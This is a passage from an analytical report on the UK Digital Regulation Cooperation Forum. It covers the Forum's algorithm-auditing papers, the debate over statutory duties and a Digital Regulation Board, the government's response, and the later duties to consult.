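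In the DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), the four regulators agreed on six areas of shared concern: transparency, fairness, access to information and services, resilience of infrastructure, people's ability to make their own decisions, and healthy competition. They found that organisations often knew little about the origins or limits of the algorithms they bought or used. They also warned that having a person check an algorithm's decisions is not a foolproof safeguard, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The regulators acknowledged that their own understanding of the risks was limited.

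The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) comes closer to the promised report. It divides audits into three types. A governance audit checks whether an organisation has suitable policies and has followed them. An empirical audit tests what a system does. For example, the ASA created digital avatars to find out whether children were being shown gambling advertisements. A technical audit examines the data, code or methods inside the system. Empirical audits can reveal a problem without explaining it, so the regulators suggested using them before a slower and more expensive technical audit.

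Google's commitments on Chrome gave the regulators a current example of two kinds of audit. An independent monitoring trustee would check Google's internal processes (a governance audit), and Google and the CMA would test the new tools' effects on matters such as publishers' revenue (an empirical audit).

The regulators acknowledged that auditing has limits. A company may retrain an algorithm weekly or even daily, and an earlier audit may then no longer be valid. Some models also learn separately on each user's device, so there is no single version to test. Outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, anyone could sell audits without proving their competence, and there were no agreed standards to audit against. The DRCF considered letting approved private auditors certify systems. These auditors could cover many more systems than regulators could, but the regulators would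 lose some control. The DRCF therefore suggested that private audits may work better alongside official checks than in place of them.

This is a useful guide to the subject, but it falls short of the shared tools the workplan had led people to expect. Both papers carry a notice that they do not indicate any member's current or future policy, and in both the regulators ask for comments on what to do next. The regulators gained a better understanding of one another's powers, but in April 2022 a company using algorithms still had no common impact assessment that would satisfy all four.

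The other three projects had no dates, and the regulators did less on them in public. On design frameworks, the DRCF reported workshops among its members, but did not report the working group with industry or the public store of research. On advertising, the members held three internal workshops and set up a group of experts, who contributed to advice that the CMA and Ofcom gave the government on fair terms between platforms and news publishers. On encryption, the members consulted outsiders, but the DRCF did not publish its summary of the discussion until July 2022. The members also launched a joint programme to look out for new technologies, and opened an online library with more than 80 pieces of research from eight public bodies and regulators.

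The Forum did get its secretariat, and a chief executive, whom the workplan had not mentioned. Ofcom's *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum* (2021) announced the appointment on 1 November 2021, two weeks before Whitehead started. Whitehead had worked at Channel 4, the BBC and Google, and the Google connection drew criticism. The Stack's *Former Google executive appointed to lead new UK Digital Regulators Forum* quotes one observer who found the choice "astounding" because the CMA was investigating Google.

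The Stack mistakenly called the Forum a regulator, which made the job sound more powerful than it was. Whitehead could not decide the Google case or instruct the CMA. But a chief executive could influence which subjects the members worked on together, and these included Google's cookies, so the concern had some basis. Experience inside a large platform was also the kind of expertise the regulators said they lacked. Whitehead's first workplan, in April 2022, described the previous year as one of building foundations and set out a move to "execution and delivery".

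## The case for legal duties and powers: the debate of 2021

The Forum's founders doubted that voluntary cooperation would be enough in the long run. In November 2020 the government had asked the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom whether digital regulators needed further help to work together. In their answer, which the Forum published on 4 May 2021, the three regulators acknowledged "the potential limitations of a voluntary approach" and asked the government to consider changing the law. They were willing to accept new legal duties, but not a new body above them such as the Digital Authority.

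### The information gateway problem

Regulators hold a great deal of confidential information about companies, and the law limits what they can do with it. In their paper, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's founders explained how Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 restricts sharing:

1. A public authority generally may not disclose information about a person or business that it obtained through its work under the Act or certain other laws, such as the Competition Act 1998.
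2. The Act makes exceptions, known as gateways. An authority may disclose information with the consent of whoever provided it, or to carry out its own statutory functions. It may also disclose information to help another body carry out functions under laws on a specified list.
3. That list includes the Competition Act and the Communications Act 2003, so the CMA and Ofcom can each pass on information that the other needs.
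4. The list does not include the UK GDPR or the Data Protection Act 2018. The CMA therefore cannot use this gateway to help the ICO enforce data protection law.

Despite this gap, the CMA can still show the ICO a document if doing so helps the CMA's own case. Under the Data Protection Act, there are also few circumstances in which another law can prevent a body from giving the ICO information it needs for its work.

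The founders' wider complaint was that the gateways generally serve one regulator's functions at a time and do not provide for joint work. For example, the CMA could have asked the ICO for advice on a confidential Google document about the replacement for cookies, but it would have been less clear whether the two could use the document to plan a joint project on online advertising. Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of technology and innovation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 November 2021 that the regulators had needed "to tread very carefully" in the Google case (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

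The regulators planned to update their written agreements on sharing information, but such agreements cannot override an Act. The regulators wanted, at a minimum, a new information-sharing gateway in the Enterprise Act for cooperation on digital matters, covering the ICO, Ofcom and the Digital Markets Unit. They also suggested a broader gateway for more regulators, but warned that the government would have to consider its effect on companies' confidence.

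### Three possible duties

The regulators' statutes also limit what each can consider in a decision. The CMA's duties concern consumers, the ICO's concern the people whose data organisations hold, and Ofcom's concern both consumers and citizens. A regulator might see that its decision would cause problems in another's field but have no clear legal basis for considering them. The founders gave the government three options, which it could combine.

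Aligned supplementary duties would give the regulators a common additional aim, such as promoting the interests of consumers and citizens. Ofcom already had a duty like this, which let it pursue aims as different as competition in telecoms and variety in television. With a similar duty, the CMA could more easily count a loss of privacy against a remedy that increased competition. The founders did not want to turn the CMA into a second privacy regulator, so each regulator's reason for acting would still have to come from its main functions.

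A duty to consult would require a regulator to seek and take account of the views of others with relevant expertise. The regulators already had general duties to consult, and could respond to one another's public consultations. A specific duty would make these exchanges more visible to companies and clarify when a regulator could act on what it heard. To limit delay, the regulators could consult one another and industry at the same time. They might also keep some discretion over when to consult, but perhaps have to explain any decision not to.

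A duty to cooperate would go further, covering informal advice and information sharing. The founders' precedent was the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which requires the FCA to take the steps it considers appropriate to cooperate with the Bank of England on financial stability. The FCA must also coordinate with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Each must consult the other before doing anything that might materially harm the other's objectives. But the duty to coordinate applies only where it is compatible with a regulator's own objectives and the burden is proportionate, so neither regulator has to give way to the other.

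These duties would not have settled a dispute between the CMA and the ICO either. The founders suggested that regulators explain publicly how they had taken wider concerns into account. Ofcom already had to do something similar when its own duties conflicted in an important case. The founders' suggestion would have made trade-offs easier to see, but each regulator would still have decided them alone.

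In its Plan for Digital Regulation, published in July 2021, the UK government promised to examine changes to regulators' legal duties that would encourage coherence. It also raised the idea of statutory support for coordination in its consultations on data protection and digital competition.

### The Digital Regulation Board

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported new duties but wanted more. In its report of 13 December 2021 it called the Forum "a small step in the right direction" and recommended turning it into a statutory Digital Regulation Board:

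- The Board could resolve conflicts by directing its members.
- An independent chair, accountable to Parliament, would lead it, and other independent members would join the chair on the board.
- The member regulators would have legal duties to consult and cooperate, and could share powers and regulate jointly.
- Other statutory regulators with significant digital interests would become full members. Advisory bodies and non-statutory regulators would take part on issues within their fields.

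The committee also repeated its 2019 call for a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament. The joint committee would scrutinise the Board, the regulators' use of their powers and coordination between government departments.

The Board was a more modest proposal than the Digital Authority, since it would grow out of the Forum. The committee admitted that a shortage of skilled staff might make its original plan hard to achieve in the short term, and it warned against merging regulators. The Board would still have the power to direct regulators, as the Authority would have had.

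### The evidence after one year

When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard its witnesses in November 2021, the Forum was 16 months old and well short of the end of its first workplan. The regulators could point to the joint statement on competition and data protection, the Google case and Ofcom's guidance for video-sharing platforms, which referred throughout to the ICO's children's code. But Kate Davies of Ofcom told the committee she hoped that Ofcom and the ICO would have joined up their work on children anyway, though the Forum had made them do it earlier and more actively. Will Hayter of the CMA said that cooperation could have happened before, but was now much more likely. These are fair answers, but they make it hard to tell how much the Forum itself had achieved.

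The critics had no example of a regulator abandoning the Forum or of a serious dispute it had failed to settle. Lord Lipsey, a committee member, described complaining to the advertising regulator, the ASA, which passed his complaint to the FCA. The FCA rejected it, although Lipsey was fairly sure the ASA would have upheld it. The story shows that it can matter which regulator handles a complaint, but not that a statutory board would have handled this one better.

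Abrusci, in *written evidence (DRG0009)*, thought it was too early to judge the Forum. So did the charitable foundation Carnegie UK, whose *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2021) pointed out that, apart from data protection law, little specifically digital regulation was in force for the members to cooperate on.

The best evidence for changing the law came from the regulators, who had good reason to present the voluntary model as a success. In October 2021 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum told the committee that it expected the model's limitations to become "more acute" for some members as new digital laws took effect.

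### Speed or permanence

Speed was again the main argument for the voluntary model. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 23 November, Chris Philp, then the digital economy minister, called the Forum the right step for the time being, though "nothing is set in stone". Almond argued that the regulators could move "further and faster" without a separate organisation to coordinate them, but also said that they would need some legislative reform to realise the full potential of their cooperation.

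Abrusci, a law lecturer who had advised DCMS on digital regulation, worried about how long cooperation would last. Regulators that had chosen to coordinate could later change their minds, so it was hard for them to make long-term commitments. Abrusci proposed a statutory duty to coordinate or cooperate, modelled on financial regulation.

Carnegie UK strongly opposed creating any new body, which it thought would be costly and distracting. But it thought that cooperation would depend heavily on the personalities of senior managers, and that appointing a "lone wolf" to run one regulator would make the others less effective. It suggested adding reciprocal duties to cooperate whenever Parliament amended the relevant laws.

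This seems a sensible middle course. The argument about speed is a good reason not to build a new organisation, but a much weaker reason not to create a duty to cooperate. Parliament could have added a duty to bills the government was already preparing, and the Forum could have kept working in the meantime. A duty would make it harder for a reluctant chief executive to stop cooperating altogether, though it would not make them cooperate well.

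### Who settles conflicts

Davies did not think the regulators' objectives conflicted very often, and thought the regulators could reasonably expect companies to find ways of keeping children safe that also protected their privacy. Hayter said that the CMA and the ICO had written their joint statement partly to counter the "narrative" that competition and data protection are naturally in tension.

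Abrusci replied, in effect, that they would sometimes conflict, and that the Forum had neither an independent chair nor a procedure for managing the trade-off. Abrusci also saw a risk of a power imbalance between members. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 16 November that he expected Ofcom to dominate once it had taken on online safety and 300 more staff (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

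Encryption is a harder case for Davies than age checks. The LSE Law, Technology and Society Research Group, which Murray directed, told the committee that one regulator might favour encryption to protect users' privacy while another tried to limit it to protect children. A company may be able to check a user's age while collecting little data, but it cannot easily check messages for signs of abuse while keeping them end-to-end encrypted. Match Group, an online dating company, suggested considering equivalent powers for the regulators so that firms could not sidestep any one of them.

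The critics were probably right that serious conflicts would arise, but their solution was incomplete. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted the Board's independent chair to resolve them, but did not set out how the chair should choose between privacy and children's safety. Like the proposal for a Digital Authority, the committee's plan also left open what a regulator should do if a direction conflicted with the regulator's own statute. Abrusci had warned that regulators might find the Digital Authority intrusive and limit their cooperation with it. A Board with the power to direct them could have met the same resistance.

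### Who has a seat

Davies told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that expanding the Forum too quickly would make it harder to get work done. Most other regulators were interested in only part of the programme. The ASA, for example, might want to discuss online advertising. The Forum had held one round table with other regulators and planned another before the end of the year.

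Murray was much more critical. Murray welcomed the Forum as better than nothing, but called it "a defensive response" by regulators who feared that Parliament would otherwise impose something on them, and the worst of the possible frameworks. The workplan covered children's services, but the Children's Commissioner, whose statutory job is to represent children's interests, had no seat. Murray thought it would also have helped during the pandemic to invite Public Health England and the NHS bodies that dealt with health data. Murray suspected that members were cooperating unwillingly, but admitted being unable to prove it.

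The LSE group similarly argued that the Forum was concentrating power in the "big four" regulators and missing the expertise of others, such as the Gambling Commission and the Internet Watch Foundation. Murray directed the group, so its view was not really independent of his.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's proposal for partial membership answers much of Davies's objection. The ASA could attend discussions of advertising and skip those on encryption. The Forum could also have adopted this arrangement voluntarily. In the debate on the committee's report, a minister told the Lords that by July 2022 the Forum's round tables had included the Gambling Commission, the Bank of England, the Electoral Commission and several others. But these bodies still attended as guests rather than members.

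### Who answers to Parliament

Almond considered it a strength of the Forum that each member still answered to Parliament for its own decisions. Lord Foster, a committee member, thought it unclear how a regulator could be individually accountable for joint guidance on which it might have had to compromise. Almond replied that voluntary cooperation would eventually reach its limits and that the regulators would need a suitable legal framework.

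Murray wanted a body that reported to Parliament, and told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the Forum should have chosen its chief executive through the public appointments system, with parliamentary oversight. Murray considered Gill Whitehead highly capable, but thought an independent process would have helped answer concerns about Whitehead's previous work at Google. Match Group supported a joint parliamentary committee because the Forum's members were linked to different government departments. Such a committee could call the Forum, its members and ministers to give evidence.

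The regulators were open to more scrutiny. Hayter said that better questions from Parliament "keep us on our toes", and Davies was happy to appear before committees if the arrangements stayed flexible. Philp saw "quite a lot to recommend" ongoing scrutiny by members of both Houses. A joint committee would have left the regulators' powers and the Forum's legal form unchanged, so the objections to a statutory board did not apply to it.

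### The government's reply and the later duties

The government replied on 28 March 2022 and rejected both the Board and the joint committee. Besides their concern about blurred responsibilities, ministers argued that the government and Parliament should manage trade-offs between regulators, and that a joint committee risked duplicating the work of existing ones (House of Lords Library, 2022). Within Parliament, the joint committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill wanted a new committee, while the Commons committee that scrutinised DCMS preferred to rely on existing ones.

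The argument about trade-offs is strong. Choosing between privacy and children's safety is partly a political decision, and an appointed chair would have no democratic mandate to make it. But as Almond had pointed out, changing the law takes years, while a company can launch a new product in weeks or months. Until Parliament acts, each regulator has to decide under its existing statute.

Baroness Stowell, by then chair of the Lords committee, welcomed the government's support for more joined-up work but maintained that Parliament needed to scrutinise how regulators cooperated, according to WiredGov's *Government responds to Committee's report on digital regulation* (2022).

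The government accepted that voluntary arrangements would sometimes fall short. In the July 2022 debate, the minister told peers, including members of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, about three planned changes. Ofcom would be able to share information with other regulators for its online safety work. The Digital Markets Unit would have to consult the FCA, Ofcom, the ICO, the Bank of England and the PRA. The ICO would have to consult other regulators when considering growth, innovation and competition.

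Both duties to consult later became law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires the CMA to consult those five bodies when its use of the new digital markets powers might harm their ability to do their own work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the data protection regulator to consult other regulators, at times it considers appropriate, about how its work may affect growth, innovation and competition.

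These are duties of the kind the founders proposed in 2021, but each binds only one regulator and leaves it considerable discretion. Neither Act places all the Forum's members under a general duty to cooperate or gives the Forum a statutory basis, and in 2026 it remains a voluntary body.
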